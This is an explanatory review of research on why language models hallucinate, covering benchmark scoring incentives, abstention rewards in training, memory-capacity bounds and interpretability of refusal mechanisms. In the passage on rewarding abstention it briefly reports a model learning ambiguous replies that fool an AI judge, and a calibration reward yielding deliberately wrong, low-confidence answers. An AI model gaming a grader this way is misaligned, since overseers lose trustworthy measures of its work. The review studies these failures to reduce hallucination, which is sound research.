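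Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so saying "I don't know" may well score lower than giving a false answer.

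On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Grading by accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead by about 5 percentage points, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

A test can instead subtract points for errors. To encourage answers only above a confidence threshold t, it can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1−t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.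 With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The net score that Artificial Analysis uses is the same rule at t = 0.5, where the penalty is 1.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Some school examinations have penalised wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the prompt, and that developers of the main benchmarks should adopt it instead of leaving it to specialised hallucination tests. Their 2026 version calls a question with a stated scoring rule an open rubric. It also uses a simpler rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, which leaves the model's best choice unchanged. At t = 0.75, abstaining scores 0.75, while a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 on average.

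The argument for stating the scoring rule is that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, but a wrong load limit for a lift could kill someone. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model's score depends partly on whether its tendency to guess happens to suit that penalty, which is unrelated to its knowledge. Once the rule is in the prompt, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. GPT-5-mini did this to some extent. When the prompt asked for a best guess every time, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

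Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would make a method for reducing hallucination more attractive to developers. The method generates two answers to each question and has the same model check whether they agree. It returns the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. They ran it on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models of the time. The table gives the results without a stated rule, with the percentages of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

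| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the false answers but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the method scored higher than the plain model at every penalty, including zero. However, the researchers changed the method for the zero-penalty case. Because the prompt there told the model never to abstain, they had it pick the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points.

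At penalties of 3 and 9, all four plain models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Smaller models may respond even less to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave the same kind of rule to 12 versions of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the prompts also restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

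| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The line about abstaining changed the models' behaviour greatly, but the threshold had little effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the stricter thresholds. Moon then showed each model its own answer and a stated probability that it was right, and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. The models still barely adjusted to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did adjust to it in this exercise, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 points. So a high abstention rate under an open rubric is poor evidence that a model weighs its chance of being right against the penalty.

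Other tests of stated incentives gave mixed results. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, where a model should answer almost any question it can reasonably guess at. *I-CALM* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged and states the payoffs in the prompt. Moon reports that it found rewarding abstention had far more effect than penalizing errors. Open rubrics can change which model ranks first, but stating a rule in the prompt does not reliably change a model's behavior.

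### Copying answers that the model does not know

Post-training can teach a model to guess even before anyone scores its answers. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, also called behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, many of them written by people. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that this teaches a model to hallucinate whenever the examples contain facts the model has not learned.

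Suppose the fine-tuning examples include 1,000 questions about which country a village is in, and the base model can answer 700 of them correctly. For the other 300, the writer looked up the correct country, which the model could not have predicted. Fine-tuning still raises the probability of that country's name, but never of "I don't know", because no example contains those words. The model therefore learns to name a country when it gets a new question, whether or not its weights hold the answer.

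Adding some refusals to the examples doesn't fully solve the problem. If the writers put "I don't know" for villages they can't find, the model will learn to decline some questions it could have answered, and it will still be trained on confident answers to questions it couldn't. To avoid this, the writers would have to know what the model knows. In a related argument, Katie Kang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning examples. This suggests testing the model first and writing "I don't know" only for the questions it fails. Moon cites several studies from 2024 that taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge.

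Behaviour cloning explains why models readily answer, even if no test rewards guessing. The example answers can all be true, and the training loss never compares answering with abstaining. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. Schulman's argument predicts the later rise, but new facts may also have overwritten old ones, as the interference account proposes. Experiments that vary the overlap between facts can help distinguish the two explanations.

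### Training that gives credit for abstention

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of what the writers know, because it scores the model's own answers. It also provides the most direct test of the incentive account, since researchers can change the reward without changing the rest of the training.

*TruthRL* (2025) compares a binary reward, which treats abstentions and wrong answers alike, with a ternary one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Under the binary reward, the model learns nothing from a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, because every reply has the same reward. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions fall below the average and become less likely. The binary reward can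 therefore only reduce abstention, which quickly fell to nearly zero in the experiments.

With the ternary reward, a group of one abstention and one wrong answer has an average of −0.5. The abstention scores half a point above that average, so it becomes more likely. In groups that contain a right answer, abstention still becomes less likely, which is desirable because the model was able to answer. *TruthRL* observed both effects, and abstention stayed at a meaningful level overall. This is good evidence that the reward for guessing can by itself produce a model that always guesses.

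The size of the benefit and its drawbacks are harder to determine. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues as showing that ternary rewards reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the credit for abstaining across several models and datasets. A moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the credit directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

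The ternary reward corresponds to a threshold of 50%, because a guess is worth p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one half. *TIAR* describes another group's more flexible version, in which the user specifies a risk level t and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If right and wrong answers still earn 1 and −1, a guess is worth 2p − 1, so the model should answer only when p is greater than t. But models seem to have difficulty learning to adjust to t. Moon cites a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with t in the prompt left the model's decisions insensitive to it. In a study by Mohamadi and colleagues, a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to them, but models trained separately for each penalty did well at high penalties.

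Moon's own fine-tuning experiment trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 2,276 trivia questions. The model was trained to answer if its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold, either 0.5 or 0.9, and to abstain otherwise. Afterwards it answered 31% of new questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 90%. The model had learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt, and its abstentions were only loosely related to the stakes. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, that model's average score rose from −0.054 to 0.088, compared with zero for always abstaining.

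Rewarding abstention can also go wrong. A model may learn to decline everything, the subject of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). In a group-based method such as GRPO, the model could get stuck there, because once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and nothing pushes the model back towards answering. *KARL* (2026) reports that when a language model alone judged whether replies were right, wrong or abstentions, training encouraged ambiguous replies that the judge could read as correct if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't. The researchers therefore used a simple text search to pick out abstentions first.

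Another approach has the model state how confident it is in each answer and rewards it for being well calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a reward based on calibration alone can produce a model that is well calibrated but not accurate. In one comparison, the untrained model was right 9% of the time, and its confidence was off by about 51 percentage points on average. After training with a reward based only on the logarithm of the stated probability, the gap fell to 0.5 points because the model gave only wrong answers, with almost no confidence in them. Kalai and colleagues had warned of this possibility when they argued that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. Compared with the untrained model, another reward, Log-1, raised accuracy to 18% and reduced the gap to 15 points.

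### Assistants, refusals and leaderboards

The bound applies to base models, but most people use assistants that have gone through post-training, and for an assistant the bound can allow an error rate of zero. Suppose a model answers every question about birthdays with "I don't know", although 90% of the replies in its training text give a date. It makes no errors. On the judging task it rejects every true date, so its misclassification rate is 45%, which the bound doubles to 90%. But δ is also 90%, because the model always abstains and its training text does so only 10% of the time. Subtracting δ cancels the first 90%, so the bound is no longer above zero.

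Kalai and colleagues accept this, and they write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is therefore easy to misread. An assistant that declines to answer when it is unsure counts as poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it departs from its training text, but its stated confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly. Assistants do inherit the base model's gaps in knowledge. If a person's birthday was missing from the training data, the model still can't give it after post-training. Whether it guesses or declines to answer depends on the later training, which the account explains by incentives rather than by the theorem.

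A system can avoid hallucinating if it doesn't have to be useful. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". The difficulty for a general assistant is choosing which questions to decline. Moon measured how much usefulness the 12 small open models lose by declining questions. After each model had answered every question, Moon asked it whether each answer was true, converted the reply into a probability that the answer was right, and kept only the answers above a threshold. The shares below are approximate and calculated from Moon's averages.

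| Answers kept | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| Above 50% | 33% | 13% | 54% |
| Above 75% | 14% | 3% | 83% |
| Above 90% | 4% | less than 1% | 96% |

The lowest threshold removed about three quarters of the false answers but also about 30% of the correct ones. A perfect filter would have kept all 47% and removed every error. These figures are somewhat favourable, because Moon converted the models' replies into probabilities using the correct answers to the same questions. When the conversion was based on different questions, the filter sometimes did worse than always abstaining. Changing the incentive can therefore remove hallucinations without losing many correct answers only if the model can tell which of its answers are correct.

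The claim that public benchmarks cause developers to train models that guess is the least well-supported part of the account. Kalai and colleagues show that most of the benchmarks they examined reward guessing. They also state that developers in effect optimise such scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment or internal record to support it. *TruthRL* shows that a binary reward during training suppresses abstention, but not how often developers use such a reward or whether leaderboards are the reason. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the more limited claim that hallucinations persist partly because evaluations set the wrong incentives, and grants that evaluations do not directly cause them.

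Developers can also resist the pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA under the usual grading. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 compete on the same leaderboards, yet on *AA-Omniscience* Gemini was far less likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. A shared incentive can't explain that difference, which must come from the companies' choices or from how well each model can detect when it lacks the answer. A more informative experiment would be to train several copies of one base model that differ only in the benchmark used to select the final version, and compare how often they guess.

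## The view that limited memory forces errors

A network whose weights hold B bits can be in at most 2^B distinguishable states. If there are more possible sets of facts than states, at least two sets leave the network in the same state, and it gives the same answers for both even though they differ. No storage scheme can avoid these errors. Errors from interference, by contrast, depend on the scheme. The matrix store with 1,000 dimensions and 100 possible answers got 27% of questions wrong when it held 10,000 facts. The 10,000 correct answers amount to about 66,000 bits, and the scores depend on 100,000 numbers. One bit per number would have been enough to hold all the answers, so the errors came from the storage scheme rather than a lack of memory.

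### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training networks from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program drew nearly all of these at random, so a network has to store them rather than infer them. A birth date with 67,200 possible values takes 16 bits, and a university out of 300 takes 8.2. The place of work takes none because it follows from the employer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of data, puts the total at about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

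After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, networks of many sizes and shapes held about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a million parameters can hold the biographies of about 42,000 of these people. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to 1 bit. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per parameter. When the training text contained seven parts of junk for each part of biography, and each fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for biographies fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every biography reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

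Later estimates are somewhat higher. John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random tokens and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the method with sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per sequence. If a compression program using the trained network's probabilities could encode a sequence in 200 bits, the network must have stored the other 504. A small network stored 3.95 bits per parameter when all its weights were trained. *Linger and Lose* (2026) used a related estimator on facts about people and found 2.5 to 3.3 bits per parameter. Because random tokens and biographies are different material, these results can't narrow the estimate much beyond 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

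*Linger and Lose* also examined networks with very few bits per weight. These networks lost facts about individuals but kept what the texts had in common. Such a network could still write a well-formed biography with the wrong university.

### Why a full memory lets falsehoods through

Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that, under a common training objective, the best use of limited memory is to accept some falsehoods rather than forget some facts and decline to answer. They treat recall as membership testing, in which the model must decide whether a claim, such as a person's date of birth, belongs to the set of facts or to the much larger set of plausible falsehoods. The facts are a random selection, so the model can't use patterns to identify them. Guo and Li also assume a closed world, in which training covers every fact and every other claim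 counts as false. The errors therefore don't come from the unseen facts behind the singleton rate, and a model with enough memory would make none.

A filter that never rejects a true fact but wrongly accepts a share ε of non-facts needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact, or 6.6 bits when ε is 1%. Because facts are rare, each state of the filter's memory accepts about a share ε of all claims. If there are n facts, chosen at random, the probability that a given state accepts all of them is about εⁿ. The filter needs a suitable state for every possible set of facts, so it needs at least about 1/εⁿ states, which takes n log₂(1/ε) bits.

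A rate of 1% sounds low, but falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The table assumes 1,000 non-facts for each fact.

| Memory per fact | Non-facts accepted | Falsehoods accepted per truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 500 |
| 3.3 bits | 10% | 100 |
| 6.6 bits | 1% | 10 |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 1 |
| 13.3 bits | 0.01% | 0.1 |

At 6.6 bits per fact, the filter accepts ten falsehoods for every truth. Each further bit halves that number.

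This bound on filters dates from 1978. Guo and Li extend it to models that give each claim a confidence x between 0 and 1. When facts are very rare, the least memory that suffices is

bits per fact = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)), with the sum running over all confidences x

Here P(x) is the probability that a fact receives confidence x, and Q(x) is the same probability for a non-fact. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much P differs from Q. In the filter, facts always receive confidence 1 and non-facts receive confidence 1 with probability ε, so the sum is again log₂(1/ε).

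Guo and Li then derive the best confidences under logarithmic loss, which for confidence x is −ln x for a fact and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. Every fact gets the same confidence, as does a share q of the non-facts, and all other non-facts get zero. The memory per fact determines q, which is 1% at 6.6 bits. No threshold can remove these errors without also removing the facts, because both have the same confidence. Giving those non-facts slightly lower confidence than the facts would also take memory, and using that memory to move more non-facts to zero reduces the loss more.

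The model's confidence in these falsehoods depends on how training weights facts and non-facts. If the two groups have equal total weight in the loss, Guo and Li's formulas imply a confidence of 99% at 6.6 bits per fact. If each of the 1,000 non-facts counts as much as the one fact, the best confidence is 9%, or one in eleven, which is the true share of facts among the claims the model accepts. So limited memory makes some falsehoods indistinguishable from facts, but it doesn't by itself make the model confident in them.

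The same theorem also allows forgetting. In yes-or-no decisions, a filter can accept fewer falsehoods by rejecting more facts. With 6.6 bits per fact, a filter that may reject half the facts can lower its false-acceptance rate from 1% to 0.0025%. It then accepts one falsehood for every 20 truths, instead of ten for every truth. Limited memory does rule out accepting some facts and no falsehoods at all, since the memory required grows without limit as plausible falsehoods multiply. A developer who penalises false answers heavily should therefore prefer a forgetful model, so the choice between forgetting and hallucinating depends on incentives.

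Guo and Li tested their prediction on small transformers, which they trained to distinguish 15,145 random strings of letters, the "facts", from all other strings of the same length. As predicted, some non-facts scored as high as the facts, and the divergence between the two sets of scores was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the networks' error rates. But when training put little weight on the facts, both sets of scores spread out, which the theorem does not predict. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on 10,000 book numbers or random 13-digit numbers gave divergences 14% to 22% above the minimum. The close fit may not carry over to language models in general, because these networks learned to judge claims from labelled facts and non-facts, while a language model learns from unlabelled text and has to generate its answers.

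### Facts never covered and facts stored too coarsely

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, derive a bound for a model that has to answer questions. There are N questions, each with K equally likely answers. The model sees the answers to M of them, keeps at most B bits, and must answer every question. Its average error then satisfies

error ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

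The first term is the error on facts that the model saw but stored too coarsely. The second is the error on questions it never saw, where it can only guess. The function δ(r) gives the lowest possible error rate with r bits per fact. It equals 1 − 1/K, the error rate of pure guessing, when r is zero, and falls to zero when r reaches log₂ K. The function comes from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression.

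Suppose there are 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and a model has 160 bits of memory. An exact answer takes 3.3 bits, so the model can store 48 answers perfectly. If it guesses the rest, it gets about 543 questions right. If it has seen all 5,000 answers and spreads its 160 bits over them as efficiently as possible, it can get about 845 right, though it still gets about 83% wrong. If the goal is to maximise correct answers, storing many facts imprecisely can therefore be better than storing a few exactly.

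This calculation leaves out the memory needed to record which questions appeared in training. Guo and Li's theorem concerns that memory, which can exceed the memory needed for the answers. Recording which 500 of the 5,000 questions appeared in training, so that the model can decline the rest, takes about 2,300 bits, while storing the 500 answers takes only about 1,700.

Wang and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern using LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices that a developer adds to a model whose weights stay frozen. An adapter's rank determines its size. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to associate random names with random digits and then asked it for the digits. A guess would be wrong 90% of the time. The table shows the share of wrong answers about names that appeared in training.

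| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

The adapters were probably far from full, although the result looks like a memory filling up. The digits for 28,672 names take about 95,000 bits, and the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million weights. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on attention layers, the kind used here, store less than others. They measured 0.53 bits per weight on a smaller Qwen model, but even at that rate the rank-4 adapter could hold 1.6 million bits. Short training is a likelier cause. Each fact appeared only 20 times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li needed about 1,000 exposures to reach full capacity. Interference may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues themselves caution that rank is just a proxy for memory.

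They also compared independent facts with facts that follow from one another. When each underlying fact determined the answers to ten questions, the error on 8,192 questions was 9%, compared with 45% when the facts were independent. This fits the limited-memory account, since the model had only about 820 independent facts to store. But with 28,672 questions and 2,868 underlying facts, the error was 56%, higher than for 8,192 independent facts. Evidently the number of questions matters as well as the amount of information in the answers.

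### Rules and arbitrary facts

If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model has to store the first two facts but can derive the third from a rule. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, use this distinction to divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts:

total information = rules + arbitrary facts + record of the training sample

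The last part is information about which true statements happened to appear in training, such as whether the text mentioned that Carol is Alice's grandmother. It doesn't help the model tell true claims from false ones. Suppose F bits remain for n arbitrary facts after the other two parts. A model that accepts all n facts must then also accept at least a fraction 2^(−F/n) of the false claims. As in Guo and Li's theorem, this bound holds when facts are very rare among the possible claims.

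Suppose a model has 100,000 bits of memory for 10,000 arbitrary facts, or 10 bits each. Its false-acceptance rate can then be as low as 0.1%. If learning the rules takes up a third of that memory, 6.7 bits per fact remain and the minimum rises to 1%. A model that has learned the rules perfectly may therefore still hallucinate about arbitrary facts, and learning the rules can make this worse if total memory is fixed. Rules also save memory when one rule replaces thousands of facts that the model would otherwise store separately.

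Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial network of such relations and counted the false claims that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring true fact. At a given model size, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 produced more of these false claims, even though the numbers of arbitrary and derived facts in training stayed the same. Small and medium-sized models generally did best with an intermediate share of derived facts, while larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. A single true fact with a very low score can add many false claims to the count, which makes the measure unreliable. Xu and colleagues also did not measure the three parts of the budget, so the experiments support the theory only qualitatively.

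### Whether real models are near their limit

If memory limits what models can recall, larger models should know more rare facts, and better training methods should help little at a given size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found both. On 1,400 questions of varying obscurity, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Newer models were not measurably better than older ones of the same size. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total parameter count predicted accuracy better than the number in use, as expected if idle parameters still store facts.

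Li's results fit the memory account well, but they don't rule out interference, which should also decrease in larger networks. Li counted only correct answers, so the results measure how much the models know, not how often they hallucinate when they don't know the answer.

For better-known facts, the largest models seem to have more than enough memory. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave 13 models the beginning of a Wikipedia passage and had them supply the next fact by completing the sentence or answering a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models could supply 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts. Yet without the passage, and without reasoning before they answered, the same models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts. Missing storage can't explain why a model failed to recall facts it had stored, and reasoning first recovered 40% to 65% of those facts.

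The two criteria somewhat exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either task with the passage, but it counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered four questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. Still, Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference with their adapters. A model that had learned 512 facts got 3.5% of them wrong when the question used familiar wording and 15% when it was paraphrased.

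A retrieval system searches documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so the model does not need to hold the facts in its weights. Retrieval should help most with rare, arbitrary facts, provided that the search finds the right passage and the model copies it correctly. But having the answer in the prompt should also help a model that guesses because guessing is rewarded, or that confuses facts because of interference, so the success of retrieval is weak evidence that limited memory forces errors.

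The measured capacities also make it doubtful that large models are full. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters could hold 42 billion of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, about five for every living person. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 7 billion parameters could hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, although their figure for how much information those texts contain is little more than an informed guess.

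Guo and Li argue that far less memory is available for arbitrary facts than these totals suggest. Training favours general patterns of language and reasoning, which lower the loss more than any single rare fact, and common training methods discourage pure memorisation. They cite a 2025 study by Pan, Wang and Li, who trained networks on 400,000 invented profiles. A network with about 253 million parameters was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in training. The networks wrote fluent but false profiles for people they had not learned.

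But if those profiles contained about 48 bits each, like Allen-Zhu and Li's, together they would take up only about 4% of that network's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. The network probably failed to learn the rare people because they appeared too few times in its training data, not because it had run out of space. Guo and Li's theorem still applies, because it depends on how much information the weights hold about the facts, whatever the reason for the shortage. But the reason affects the remedy. A model with spare capacity needs rare facts repeated more often in training, whereas a full model needs more parameters or fewer facts.

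## The view that a faulty decision to answer is the cause

A model that lacks a fact can still decline to answer. Limited memory and rare facts therefore don't explain why a model with nothing stored about a village still guesses which country it is in. According to the fourth account, the model guesses because of a failure in its mechanism for declining, a mechanism that post-training largely creates.

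### A default towards declining

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced such machinery in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They approximated the model's computation with a large set of interpretable features and worked out how much each feature raised or lowered the score of a particular output token. They tested the model with Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball, since the name of a sport nearly always follows such words. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

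Two groups of features favoured different first tokens for that reply. Features for sports raised the scores of tokens naming sports, while a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer" raised the score of the apology more. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant also activate the "can't answer" group, so the model seems to tend towards declining any question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this tendency.

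For the question about Michael Jordan's sport, however, features for Jordan activated other features that represent a known person or a known answer. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

Under this arrangement, a model can give an answer even when its evidence is weak. Suppose the token that opens a refusal has a score of 5 − 6k, where k is 0 for an unknown name and 1 for a very familiar one, and the only alternative is a token that opens an answer, with a weak score of 3. For an unknown name, the softmax gives the answer a probability of 12%. At k = 0.6, the refusal's score drops to 1.4 and the answer's probability rises to 83%. The model has no better evidence for the answer, but it now answers most of the time. This could explain why a model presents a poorly supported answer as true, which the interference account does not explain.

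The Anthropic researchers found a case of this kind when they asked the model to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of their own team, the model declined. Several of the known-person and known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, but the known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Suppressing these features strongly enough in the Karpathy question made the model decline. Activating them in the Batson question made it hallucinate. Activating them in the Batkin question made it name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

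This is good evidence about a few prompts, but the researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get these effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name features also didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the proposed circuit doesn't explain why. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy case shows that a false answer can arise in this way, but not how often it does.

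If the decision to answer depends mainly on whether the subject is familiar, it will often be wrong for individual facts. Suppose a model recognises the names of 1,000 researchers and has stored the employers of 900 of them but the dissertation titles of only 50. If a familiar name is enough to make it answer, the model will give 100 wrong employers and 950 wrong titles. The account therefore predicts that many hallucinations will concern obscure facts about well-known subjects. The limited-memory account also predicts that the model will lack these facts, but it doesn't explain why the model would guess more readily about a famous person than about an unknown one.

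### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names in Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if a model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

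They then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. For each feature, they compared its activity on the last token of known and unknown names:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For features that detect unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest separation across the four types of subject, so a feature that worked only for films, for example, would rank low.

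The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Features for unknown names were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. However, the discarded subjects include those about which a model could recall only one fact, where a decision based on familiarity is particularly likely to go wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the features behave in doubtful cases, although they do separate the clear ones.

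Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether the features affect behaviour in the chat versions of the models, which have gone through post-training. They added a multiple α of a feature's direction d to the running sum x:

x_new = x + α d

In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-name direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% on 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player, but adding the known-name direction made it invent an answer.

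The added vector was about twice as long as the running sum itself, so these results are weak evidence of what the direction does at normal strength. Another test avoids this problem by changing the model's weights so that no layer could add anything in the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally relies on this direction when it declines to answer. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

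The sparse autoencoders had been trained only on the base model, yet the directions they found affected refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to create the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names, and post-training connects it to refusal.

The same directions also affect recall. Attention heads are units in the attention part of a layer, and some of them copy facts from the position of a name to the end of the question. These heads give less weight to names the model does not recognise. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this weight even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. A model that wrongly treats a familiar name as unknown may therefore fail to retrieve a stored fact, as well as being more likely to decline to answer.

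### Neurons that predict a false answer

A feature's direction usually involves many neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts hallucination. They measured how much each neuron contributes to the output of its feed-forward layer. If neuron i has activation a_i and output vector v_i, its contribution is

c_i = length of a_i v_i / length of (a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n)

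For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 1. If the layer's total output has length 20, the neuron's contribution is 5%. Most real contributions are far smaller, because a layer has thousands of neurons. The measure doesn't include the direction of a neuron's output, so we can't use it to determine which answers the neuron makes more likely.

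Gao and colleagues asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. GPT-4o identified the tokens that contained the answer, so the researchers could average each neuron's contribution over those tokens and, separately, over the rest of the reply.

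They trained a classifier that adds up the contributions of all D neurons in the model, each multiplied by a learned weight w, and converts the sum into a probability:

P(false answer) = σ(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_D c_D)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Only the answer tokens of false replies were positive examples. Correct answers and the remaining tokens of every reply were negative examples, which made the classifier less likely to select neurons that are active in all answers or all text. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B the classifier used about 0.002% of the neurons, or roughly nine out of 459,000.

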